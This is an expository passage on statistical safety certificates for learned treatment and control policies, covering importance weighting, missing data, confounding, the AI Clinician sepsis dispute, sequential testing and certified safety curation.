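Audits can also continue after deployment. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes with conformal martingales, which are related to the betting methods for means. A simple version starts with an imaginary \$1, multiplies it by 2.8 for each audited miss and by 0.8 for each patient within range, and raises an alarm when the total reaches \$20. If the true miss rate is 10% or lower, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. At the kidney clinic, where the old threshold misses 29% of patients, the alarm would come after about 25 audited patients on average.

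The audited patients must be a random sample of those the system serves. If doctors measure drug levels only when a patient looks unwell, the audit will probably overestimate the miss rate. If they skip patients too ill for a blood test, the audit may certify a threshold that fails for the patients at greatest risk.

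## How missing data can make a certificate false

A certificate computed from old records can be false if the records leave out something the new rule will do. Any harm from that action is missing from the data, so it can't raise the estimate of harm, and the new rule can look safer than it is.

### Why missing actions hide harm

Suppose a hospital's old dosing rule gives half the patients a low dose and half a medium dose, at random. The new rule gives 45% of patients the low dose, 45% the medium dose and 10% a very high dose that the hospital has never used. In 1,000 records from the old rule, nobody had a severe reaction, so the estimated harm rate under the new rule is zero. Each record has an importance weight of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and the empirical Bernstein bound on the harm rate is 0.8%. If the very high dose harms everyone who receives it, the true rate is at least 10%.

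Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that importance weighting leaves out exactly the expected reward from actions the old policy never takes. When rewards are non-negative, a lower bound on performance stays valid despite this omission, but an upper bound on harm can fall below the true value.

The same bias can lead a hospital to choose the wrong policy, however much data it has. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, restated here in terms of harm, one policy harms 10% of patients and another harms 70%. If 60% of the second policy's choices are missing from the logs and all of them are harmful, both policies have an estimated harm rate of 10%. If slightly more of its harmful choices are missing, the second policy has the lower estimated harm rate.

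To repair the bound, the analysts can reverse the score, as they did for capping, and estimate the share of patients who stay *safe*. Let $C$ be 1 for a harmed patient and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the importance weight, and let $H$ be the true harm rate under the new rule. Let $D$ be the share of patients for whom the new rule makes a choice that the old rule never makes, and $H_D$ the part of $H$ that comes from those patients. Averaged over data from the old rule,

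$$\mathbb E[W C]=H-H_D,\qquad \mathbb E[W(1-C)]=(1-H)-(D-H_D).$$

The quantity $D-H_D$ is the share of patients who receive an untried treatment and stay safe, so it can't be negative. The second average is therefore at most the true safe share, $1-H$. Subtracting a lower bound on that average from 1 gives a valid upper bound on harm. This bound is the harm rate the new rule would have if every patient on an untried treatment were harmed, plus a margin for chance.

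In the example, no patient was harmed, and each scores 0.9. The lower bound on the safe share is 89.2%, so the upper bound on harm is 10.8%. If the hospital knows both rules, it can instead calculate $D$ and add it to the direct bound. Here that also gives 10.8%, but this method usually gives a tighter bound when harm is rare and the weights vary a lot.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three other ways to deal with missing actions:

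- **Remove them from the new policy.** In the example, this turns the new rule back into the old one. In general it can rule out the best treatment for some patients.
- **Predict their outcomes with a model.** If a model trained on the two lower doses predicts that 5% of patients on the very high dose will be harmed, it adds only half a percentage point to the estimate. The true contribution is 10 points.
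- **Consider only policies that rarely take them.** If at most 1% of a policy's choices are missing, the estimated harm rate can be too low by at most 1 point on average.

The last approach was particularly effective in experiments. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) notes that the missing actions can also differ from case to case. For example, doctors may often give a high dose to patients under 50 but never to those over 70, so the hospital has to calculate the missing share for each patient.

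### Twenty choices and 100,000 patients

Data can be missing even when the old rule has some chance of taking every action. Suppose a patient gets either a low or a high dose of a drug each day for 20 days. The old rule chooses the dose at random each day, and the new rule always gives the high dose. The drug builds up in the body, and 20 high doses in a row always cause severe harm, so the new rule harms every patient.

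There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of doses, and the old rule is equally likely to produce any of them. With 100,000 patients, the chance that nobody received 20 high doses is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.91.$$

In those 91% of datasets, every patient has a weight of zero, so the estimated harm rate and the sample variance are both zero. If exactly one patient matches, that patient's weight is 1,048,576 and the estimated harm rate is 1,049%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare huge values balance the many zeros.

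When the sample variance is zero, the empirical Bernstein bound at a 5% error rate is again about $8.6\,b/n$, where $b$ is now the largest possible weight.

| Calculation when no patient matches | Upper bound on harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum weight | about 90, or 9,000% | true but vacuous |
| Weights clipped at 100 | 0.86% | false |
| Reversed score, weights clipped at 100 | 100% | true but vacuous |

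Clipping makes the bound look usable, but the clipped estimate targets 100/1,048,576, or about 0.01%, instead of the true harm rate of 100%. More patients would only tighten the bound around that figure. Even when one patient matches, the clipped bound is about 1.2%. The procedure's real error rate is therefore close to 100%, although the certificate would list it as 5%.

No other method can do much better without further assumptions. A dataset with no matching patient looks the same whether the new rule harms everyone or no one. A procedure with a 5% error rate must keep to that rate even if the rule harms everyone, so it can give a bound below 100% in at most about 5.5% of these datasets. It must therefore refuse a rule that harms no one in at least about 94.5% of them.

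In this example, harm on a given day doesn't depend only on that day's dose. If the analysts assumed it did, they would have plenty of evidence, because about 50,000 patients received the high dose on each day, but the resulting certificate would be wrong.

### Measures of data coverage

Analysts often check data coverage before they trust a bound. Besides the effective sample size, they can look at the 99th percentile of the weights, which shows how large the biggest ones are, leaving out the top 1%. Leverage scores do a similar job for models that use features. If $x_i$ contains the features of logged case $i$, and the rows of $X$ are the features of all logged cases, its score is

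$$\tau_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. A score near 0 means that many other cases provide similar information. A score near 1 means that the fitted model depends almost entirely on that one case for some combination of features.

Steier combines these measures in a coverage gate, a test that a dataset must pass before it is used to improve a policy. Analysts learn a model of how patients respond and use it to simulate patients under the new rule. At each step, they use a classifier to estimate weights from the logged and simulated cases, and clip the largest weights. A dataset passes if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile weight is at most 30 and the 95th percentile leverage score is at most 0.5. Steier describes these thresholds as practical defaults and recommends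 stricter ones when more is at stake. Even 200 real patients with no harm would only support an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of harm.

Steier illustrates the gate with a 10-by-10 grid and 30-step episodes. The table compares those figures with the untried-dose example, where the features mark which dose a patient received.

| Measure | Needed to pass | Grid, 5,000 random episodes | Grid, 200 episodes added | Untried dose, 1,000 patients |
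|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | at least 200 | 74 | 312 | 1,000 |
| 99th percentile weight | at most 30 | 115 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 95th percentile leverage | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Result | | abstain | pass | pass |

The random episodes rarely visit the squares that the new policy prefers, so the first dataset fails. The extra 200 episodes come from running the new policy with some random moves. This can work well in a simulated grid, but a hospital collecting data this way would have to give 200 patients the treatment whose safety is in question. Steier gives no data or code for the grid, so the figures illustrate how to use the gate but don't test how often it is right.

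The untried dose passes because all three measures describe only the logged cases. Nobody in the logs received the very high dose, so it contributes no weight and no leverage score. For a single decision, the average weight reveals the gap because it is 0.9 instead of close to 1. But self-normalised weighting divides by that average, which hides the gap and would give an estimated safe share of 100%.

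The analysts could calculate leverage for the cases that the new rule would produce. With a separate feature for each dose and $\lambda=1$, the very high dose would score 1, the highest possible. But if they code the doses as 1, 2 and 4 and fit a straight line, the very high dose scores only about 0.03, because this assumes that the line continues beyond the data.

The leverage threshold also becomes easier to pass as the dataset grows, regardless of what data is missing, because the leverage scores of all logged cases add up to at most the number of features. With 100 features and at least 4,000 cases, the 95th percentile of the scores can't exceed 0.5.

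Clipping the weights can weaken the other two tests. It can raise the effective sample size, and clipping at 30 or below makes the percentile test always pass.

The gate can also fail in the 20-choice example. If the recorded state leaves out earlier doses, each day's weight is 2 for patients on the high dose and 0 for the rest. The effective sample size is then about 50,000 at every step, even if no patient received the full treatment.

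A deeper problem is that the simulated patients come from a model learned from the same logs, so the model has to extrapolate for an untried dose. If it wrongly predicts that patients on the very high dose will be stable the next day, the simulation returns them to states that the logs cover well. The weights for later days then look good, even though real patients on that dose might be critically ill. As with estimated likelihood ratios, nothing in the logged data reveals the error.

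### Causes that the records leave out

A certificate can also be false when every dose appears often in the logs. Suppose half of the patients are robust and half are frail. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but the records don't include it. Doctors give the high dose to 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones. The dose harms 1% of the robust patients who receive it and 11% of the frail patients who do.

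| Patients on the high dose | Share who are frail | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the logs | 10% | 2% |
| Under a new rule that gives it to everyone | 50% | 6% |

In the records, half of the patients received the high dose, so each high-dose patient gets a weight of 2. With unlimited data, the estimated harm rate under the new rule is 2%, so the hospital would certify the rule for a 3% limit. The average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is half the dataset, so the usual checks show no problem. Reversing the score doesn't help either, because no recorded action is missing.

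Frailty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test on the data can show that the records include every confounder. Judging whether they do requires people who know the disease and how doctors treat it. If a computer had chosen each dose at random with known probabilities, the problem wouldn't arise, because its choices couldn't depend on anything the doctor saw.

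Sensitivity analysis, which Steier recommends for this problem, asks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The hospital assumes that such causes can multiply or divide the odds of a patient receiving the high dose by at most some factor $\Gamma$. The recorded odds are 1 to 1, so a patient's true probability of receiving it is at least $1/(1+\Gamma)$, and the correct weight is at most $1+\Gamma$. Patients who received the high dose and were harmed make up 1% of the records, so

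$$\text{harm rate under the new rule}\;\le\;1\%\times(1+\Gamma),$$

before any allowance for chance. With $\Gamma=1$, meaning no hidden causes, this gives 2%. It reaches the 3% limit at $\Gamma=2$. The true value in the example is 9, which gives a bound of 10%.

The hospital can't learn $\Gamma$ from the data, but the calculation gives it a question its doctors may be able to answer, which is whether something they notice at the bedside could double the odds of a high dose. Small effects compound quickly over several decisions. With $\Gamma=1.5$ and even odds at each of ten decisions, the correct weight can be more than nine times the recorded one.

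Other methods use proxies, which are recorded measurements related to the hidden cause. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops such a method for cases where the records only partly capture a patient's state, and tests it on a sepsis simulator with eight treatment combinations. Steier notes that proxy-based intervals can be valid under structural assumptions about how the proxies relate to the hidden cause, but they are wider than ordinary ones.

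### Conditions that change after logging

Even complete records cover only the past. Suppose the rate of severe reactions to a treatment rose by one percentage point a year, from 1% to 5% over five years, with 2,000 patients each year. Over the five years, 300 of 10,000 patients had a severe reaction, which gives an exact upper bound of 3.3%. If the trend continues, next year's rate will be 6%. The most recent year alone gives an upper bound of 5.9%, which is much closer but still too low.

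The hospital could assume that the rate never rises by more than one percentage point a year and add the corresponding allowance to each year's data. The average allowance is three points, so the bound becomes 6.3%. It now holds for next year if the assumption is right.

Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day to limit this problem. They also suggest that when conditions are changing, assuming that the future will resemble the past may cause much more error than treating an average as normally distributed. An exact bound would then remove only the smaller source of error.

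### How the AI Clinician chose its policy

The treatment of sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail, is a well-documented example of these problems. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends a dose of each every four hours.

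The study used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. A clustering algorithm sorted patients' measurements into 750 states, and five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 possible actions. Survival for 90 days earned a reward of 100, and death earned −100. The system estimated how patients moved between states and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. As a precaution, it ignored any transition seen fewer than five times.

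The researchers repeated this 500 times with different clusterings and random selections of patients. They used self-normalised importance weighting and the bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound for each policy on patients held out of its training. They kept the policy with the highest bound.

This selection makes the chosen policy's bound too optimistic, as with picking the best of 20 dosing rules. Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the policy on a separate database with 79,073 admissions, which solves the selection problem. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale where 100 roughly means everyone survives. But a separate database doesn't fix problems that affect both sets of records, such as unrecorded causes or too few patients treated as the policy recommends.

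The result also depended on how the researchers modelled the doctors' behaviour. They kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases, so in the rest the bounds did not clearly show that the AI was better.

### How few patients supported such a policy

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), had examined this kind of evaluation a few months earlier. They learned their own policy from sepsis patients in the same Boston database, with the same numbers of states and actions, so their figures describe a very similar policy, but not the published one.

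The test data contained 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Even if all 25 had survived and represented sepsis patients in general, the exact upper bound on mortality would have been 11%. The matched patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer decisions to match. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

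Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid discarding patients by having the evaluated policy follow its recommendation 99% of the time and choose among the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. No patient then has a weight of zero. But if the 1% is divided evenly, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because it can only resample patients in the dataset. If nearly all the weight falls on survivors, most of the resampled datasets will also show high survival. Thomas found that combining self-normalised weighting with the bootstrap gave an error rate far above 5% when there were few trajectories.

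Gottesman and colleagues also found that a policy of never giving either treatment appeared to outperform all the others under one self-normalised estimator. The patients whose care matched that policy never needed treatment, so most of them survived. The study's learning algorithm also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried on them, more highly.

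The choice of states also had a large effect on the policy. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering with different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A bound that takes the states as given doesn't account for this variation.

### The dispute over the published result

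Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original study's figure, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to cases where the AI would have acted differently from the doctors. If doctors treat a very sick patient correctly and the patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

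They also objected to the four-hour periods. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of a vasopressor. The summarised record may then show a normal average pressure and a dose of the drug, but not the collapse that prompted it. The researchers introduced this confounding when they summarised the data, even though the hospital had recorded the collapse.

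Jeter and colleagues then built their own version using one-hour periods and data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while the system advised no treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the critics had used a different model and a small, unusual group of patients, and that a single case proves little. This is a fair objection to the reconstruction, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the weighting. They also stressed that the original work was a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment, and needed testing in clinical trials.

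They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This makes individual recommendations less speculative, but it is little evidence that the data cover whole treatments. Even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time at each of 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would have received the full sequence.

Like Gottesman and colleagues, they attributed the high score for giving no drugs to comparing only the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias couldn't explain the AI policy's score, because the AI recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. That shows the policy hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but the patients who match it could still be unusual in other ways, as the short stays in the earlier study suggest.

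As further support, they used their model to simulate patients under the doctors' policy, and it predicted 22.47% mortality, almost identical to the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the average outcome of past treatment, but it can't show that the model is right about treatments doctors rarely gave.

Another piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and are more likely to die, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will show this pattern. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the comparison would count a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect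 match.

The Boston records also dated from 2001 to 2012. A safety certificate based on them would have depended on the assumption that patients and the rest of their care hadn't changed since. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the team planned a trial in UK hospitals. Such a trial would have avoided most of these assumptions.

### Sepsis research since then

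Researchers continue to rely on old records. *TECM* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to treating surgical sepsis with heparin, still describes evaluation as a significant challenge because researchers can't ethically experiment on patients. Some researchers have studied how clinicians respond to a model's advice, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) did with a model based on the AI Clinician.

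Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, combined both approaches. They used self-normalised importance weighting to evaluate a newer model on 6,928 patients whose records it hadn't seen. The score combined survival with changes in how ill patients were. The table shows how much higher or lower the AI policy scored than the doctors.

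| Patients | AI score minus doctors' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Viable treatments vary widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal signs in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Severely ill | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The AI looks better than the doctors on average. Its advantage is significantly smaller for the two groups of complex cases in the second and third rows than for other patients, which a certificate for the overall average would not show. The intervals for those two groups include zero, so the data don't show that the AI is worse than the doctors there. The estimates could also be biased, because doctors may treat complex patients according to signs that the database doesn't contain.

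The researchers then tested 228 critical care physicians on six complex cases, using ratings from five sepsis experts to decide which treatments were best. Always following the AI's recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians working without it. Expert ratings aren't patient outcomes, and six cases are a small sample, but this evidence points to the same weakness without relying on importance weights.

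Physicians who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, although the improvement over working alone wasn't statistically significant. When the advice was poor, many chose a nearby treatment instead of the recommended one. Patients would therefore experience a policy that mixes the AI's advice with the physicians' judgement, and the old records contain no examples of it.

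## From a certificate to a decision to deploy

The hospital can treat the choice between the old rule and the new one as a statistical test. It fixes the harm limit, the error rate and the formula in advance, and deploys the new rule only if the bound meets the limit.

### False gos and false refusals

The hospital can make two mistakes. It can deploy a rule whose true harm rate is above the limit (a false go), or turn down a rule that meets the limit (a false refusal). The error rate $\delta$ bounds only false gos. The power of the test is the chance that a safe rule passes, and it can be very low even when the guarantee holds.

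Suppose the hospital runs a trial with 1,000 patients, a 3% limit and a 5% error rate. With the exact binomial bound, the drug passes if at most 20 patients react.

| True reaction rate | Chance that the drug passes | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | deploy |
| 2% | 56% | deploy |
| 2.5% | 18% | deploy |
| just over 3% | 3.3% | refuse |
| 4% | under 0.1% | refuse |

A drug with a true rate of 2% is well within the limit, but the hospital would refuse it 44% of the time. With fewer than 99 patients, the hospital would have to refuse every drug, including a harmless one. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a drug is dangerous.

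To show that the drug breaks the limit, the hospital would need a *lower* bound on harm above 3%, which takes at least 40 reactions. With 21 to 39 reactions, the data support neither conclusion. The hospital then keeps the old rule because it chose that as its default, and more data could still change the decision.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Analysts who learn a policy from data consider a huge number of candidates, which raises the same problem as picking the best of 20 dosing rules. The policy improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues avoids it by separating the search from the test:

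1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to pick a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower bound on that candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the performance floor. If not, return "No Solution Found".

The test data aren't used to choose the candidate, so even a very bad search can't raise the test's error rate. Splitting the data also gives a smaller margin than correcting for every candidate. If 800 of 1,000 records are held out for testing, Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for testing 20 candidates on all 1,000 records and 9.2 for testing a million candidates.

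For each policy, the search uses the search set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give. Among the policies whose predicted bound would pass the test, it selects the one with the highest predicted performance. If no policy's predicted bound would pass, it selects the policy with the highest predicted bound.

With few trajectories, this search tends to find policies that look excellent on the search set but fail the test. An improved version mixes each new policy with the old one. In an equal mix, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly learning from part of the search set and checking the result on the rest. This change more than halved the data that the safe algorithm needed in mountain car.

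In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor at an estimate of the old policy's performance, so the guarantee applies to that estimate and not to the old policy's true performance. If the old policy earns 0.62 and the estimate is 0.60, the algorithm can approve a policy that earns 0.61 without making an error by its own definition.

A version of the algorithm called Daedalus runs repeatedly. After each batch of data, it searches for a new candidate policy, tests it, and uses the best approved policy to collect the next batch. In mountain car, a single search with 200 trajectories and an approximate bound reached an average normalised return of about 0.6. Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of trajectories, because better policies produced more useful data. But its error rate applies to each round separately.

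### Testing one candidate after another

Suppose the hospital refuses a candidate, and its analysts return with a different one and a fresh set of records. The new test is valid, but if they test 20 unsafe candidates this way, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is again about 64%.

To limit errors across the whole series, the hospital has to divide the 5% among the tests in advance. If it plans at most 20 tests, it can allow 0.25% for each. If it doesn't know how many tests there will be, it can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the next, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%.

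Either way, safe candidates become harder to approve. At 0.25%, a drug tested on 1,000 patients passes the 3% limit only if at most 15 react, instead of 20. The chance of approving a drug with a true reaction rate of 2% falls from 56% to 15%.

If the hospital only wants more data on the same candidate, it can use a confidence sequence, which lets it keep checking as records arrive without counting each check as a separate attempt. If it tests new candidates, it has to count every attempt, including the refusals. If a company tests 20 systems at the 5% level and shows a regulator only the one that passed, the real error rate could be 64%.

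### How many passes are wrong

Even with a single test per candidate and a 5% error rate, more than 5% of the approved systems can be unsafe. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 candidates, half of them unsafe. Unsafe candidates pass 5% of the time, so the regulator approves 25 of them. If the tests have little data, safe candidates might pass only 10% of the time, which gives 50 correct approvals. One third of the 75 approved systems are then unsafe.

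In general, if a share $u$ of candidates are unsafe and safe ones pass with probability $w$, the share of passes that are wrong is

$$\frac{u\,\delta}{u\,\delta+(1-u)\,w}.$$

The table gives this share for $\delta=5\%$.

| Share of candidates that are unsafe | Safe ones pass 10% of the time | Safe ones pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 82% | 36% |

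These figures assume that every unsafe candidate has the full 5% chance of passing. Candidates far above the limit, like the 4% drug, pass much less often, so most unsafe candidates that pass will be only slightly above the limit.

The regulator can't calculate the exact share of passes that are wrong without knowing how many candidates are unsafe, but dividing the error rate by the overall pass rate gives an upper limit. With a 5% error rate, at most two thirds of passes can be wrong if 75 of every 1,000 candidates pass, and at most about 6% if 800 pass. A pass is therefore weak evidence of safety when very few candidates pass.

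### Certified safety curation

Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured both refusals and false certificates in *Certified Safety Curation*. Their method certifies the data used to train a policy, not the policy itself. It is meant for cases where nobody can write down a cost for every action, but people can compare two short clips and sometimes judge whether a whole episode was too harmful.

The tests used logged data from 15 simulated robot tasks. In five of them, robots move under a speed limit. In the other ten, they steer around hazards. Each task has a cost budget of 20 or 25 per episode, and a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost is over budget. The method works as follows:

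1. Show a labeller pairs of clips and ask which is safer. Train a neural network to give higher scores to the situations in the safer clips.
2. Score each trajectory by averaging over its situations.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random and label each as within or over budget.
4. Test whether at most 25% of the top-scoring 15% of trajectories are unsafe, with an error rate of 10%. If this selection passes, test larger ones in turn, stopping at the first failure.
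5. Train a policy to imitate the trajectories in the last selection that passed. If none passed, report a refusal and use a cautious selection without a certificate.

Step 4 is a form of Learn-then-Test. It uses an exact calculation for samples drawn from a finite pool, so it doesn't need the scores to be accurate. When Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30% of the clip comparisons, the scores got worse, but the rate of false certificates stayed within 10%. The 200 labels must be correct, however. In these experiments the benchmark's own cost function supplied them, so the results don't show the effect of human labeling errors.

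The method certified only four of the 15 tasks, though 12 of the 15 resulting policies had an average cost within budget. Eight of those 12 policies came from the 11 tasks it did not certify.

Refusals are so common partly because few of the labels are relevant. Only about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top-scoring 15%, and the selection passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. If the true unsafe share is 15%, well below the limit, the selection passes only about half the time. The labels are also strict, since with a budget of 25, a trajectory with a cost of 26 is labelled unsafe just like one with a cost of 500. A policy trained on many trajectories slightly over budget can still have a low average cost.

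### How often the certificates were false

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on nine of the 15 tasks and five from another simulator, repeating the calibration 2,000 times for each combination of task, trained scorer and number of labels. In the worst case, the method issued a false certificate 7.8% of the time, within the allowed 10%. The table shows results for seven tasks with 200 labels, along with the average cost of the policies from the main experiment.

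| Task | Certificate issued | False certificate issued | Share of certificates that were false | Policy's average cost (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% | 8.7 (25) |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% | 1 (20) |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% | 7.9 (25) |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% | 3 (20) |
| Swimmer | 10% | 0.4% | 3% | 59 (20) |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% | 21 (25) |
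| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 1 (20) |

On Ant, the method issued 25 certificates in 6,000 attempts, and all 25 were false. More than a quarter of the trajectories in every selection were unsafe, so only an unusually lucky sample could pass. The false certificates don't violate the guarantee, because their 0.4% rate is far below the 10% limit, but a user who received one would have been wrong to trust it.

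To warn users about this, the method also estimates how often it will issue a certificate and uses that estimate to compute an upper limit on the share of certificates that are false. In a further test, this limit held in all 24 cases where the method issued a certificate at least a tenth of the time. In the other 16 cases, where users most need the warning, the limit failed 15 times because the method overestimated how often it would issue a certificate.

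A team can also use the chance of a certificate to decide how many labels to collect. PointGoal1 would need about 360 labels for a 90% chance. CarGoal2, where the cleanest selection is only 3.7 points below the limit, would need over 1,000 for a 50% chance. If no selection meets the limit, collecting more labels only makes a refusal more likely.

### Choosing the limit

Haroon and Fleming also tried other limits on the unsafe share. At 5% the method certified nothing, and at 10% almost nothing. At 40% it certified eight of the nine tasks they examined.

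The looser 40% limit was adequate for simple imitation, but not for a learner that aims for high rewards. A constrained decision transformer, which learns to produce trajectories with a requested reward and cost, was retrained on several certified selections for each task. With the 25% limit, all 36 runs stayed within budget. With the 40% limit, the transformer met the budget on only 14 of 24 selections, compared with 22 for imitation. On PointGoal1, its cost was 36.8 when it learned from all the data and 41.5 when it learned from the selection certified at 40%. That selection still contained unsafe trajectories with high rewards, and the transformer preferentially reproduced them.

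The 25% limit is thus a practical choice for these learners and simulators. It does not directly apply to a hospital, where the acceptable share of harmed patients depends on how serious the harm is and how well the old rule performs.

### Clean data and an unsafe policy

A limit on unsafe training data can't replace a limit on harm, as the Swimmer results show. Only 14.5% of the data selected to train the Swimmer policy was unsafe, well within the 25% limit, although the method had not certified this selection. The policy's average cost was still 59, almost three times the budget. A larger selection produced a policy with a cost of about 15, which suggests that the smaller, more cautious one had left out examples the policy needed.

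Removing every unsafe trajectory from the data did not prevent unsafe behaviour. When Haroon and Fleming did this using the true costs, the policy for Swimmer still had an average cost of 37. A policy that imitates safe behaviour imperfectly can drift into situations that the safe trajectories never reached, where it has no example to follow.

To bound the policy's own cost, they ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes and applied Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound. Because an episode's cost can be anything from 0 to 1,000, the range alone would add about 71 to the bound with 100 episodes and a 10% error rate, far more than the whole budget. With 2,000 episodes it adds 3.5. On ten of the 15 tasks, the bound certified the policies from all five training runs.

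Two more tasks had average costs within budget but didn't pass. On CarButton2, the highest bound was 26.1 against a budget of 25. On PointCircle1, two of the five training runs had produced policies that were actually over budget.

These bounds apply to average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget. Pooling the 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming calculated that the curated policies exceed it in at most 22.4% of episodes, compared with 62.7% for policies trained on all the data. A hospital that wants to limit the number of badly harmed patients would have to limit the share of episodes over budget instead of the average cost.

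Testing the finished policy answers the hospital's question much more directly than certifying the training data, but it requires running the policy. Running 2,000 episodes is easy in a simulator, whereas in the hospital it would mean using the policy to treat 2,000 patients.

### Gates that use approximate bounds

Some deployment rules need less data but give weaker guarantees. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, describe a loop that keeps requesting data from the old policy until a new one is ready. Each round uses part of the new batch for training and the rest once for testing. The new policy takes over when a 95% bootstrap lower bound on its performance exceeds the old policy's estimated performance.

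In mountain car, each round used 20 new trajectories for training and 280 for testing. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy better than the old one, but self-normalised importance weighting never detected the improvement in ten rounds. Bounds from a fitted model and from a weighted doubly robust estimator detected it in the fourth round. On average, the importance-weighted bound was 49 points of return away from the true value, compared with 8 for the model-based bound and 6 for the doubly robust one. A pendulum problem gave similar results, with the model-based bound closest to the true value.

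Both problems have simple physics that a model can learn easily, but real patients may be harder to model. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, accepts the bootstrap's approximate error rate because exact bounds were too loose to use. The gate also compares the new policy with an estimate of the old policy's performance, without allowing for error in that estimate.

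Each round uses fresh test data, which prevents the policy from fitting the test, but errors can still accumulate over rounds. If every candidate were worse than the old policy and had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass in ten independent rounds would be 40%.

### Allowing for changes after deployment

A shop has an advantage over a hospital because it can use last year's demand to calculate what a different stock-ordering rule would have cost. This works because customers' demand doesn't usually depend on how much the shop ordered. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test ordering rules written by a language model.

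Their gate compares each new rule with a reference rule chosen in advance. It requires the lower bound on the saving to be at least as large as a mismatch margin, which allows for differences between past and future demand. Suppose a new rule would have saved \$12 a day on past demand, and the allowance for chance is \$5, so the lower bound is \$7. The shop can deploy the rule if it thinks changes in demand could reduce the saving by up to \$4, but if it thinks they could reduce it by \$8, it keeps a rule it already trusts.

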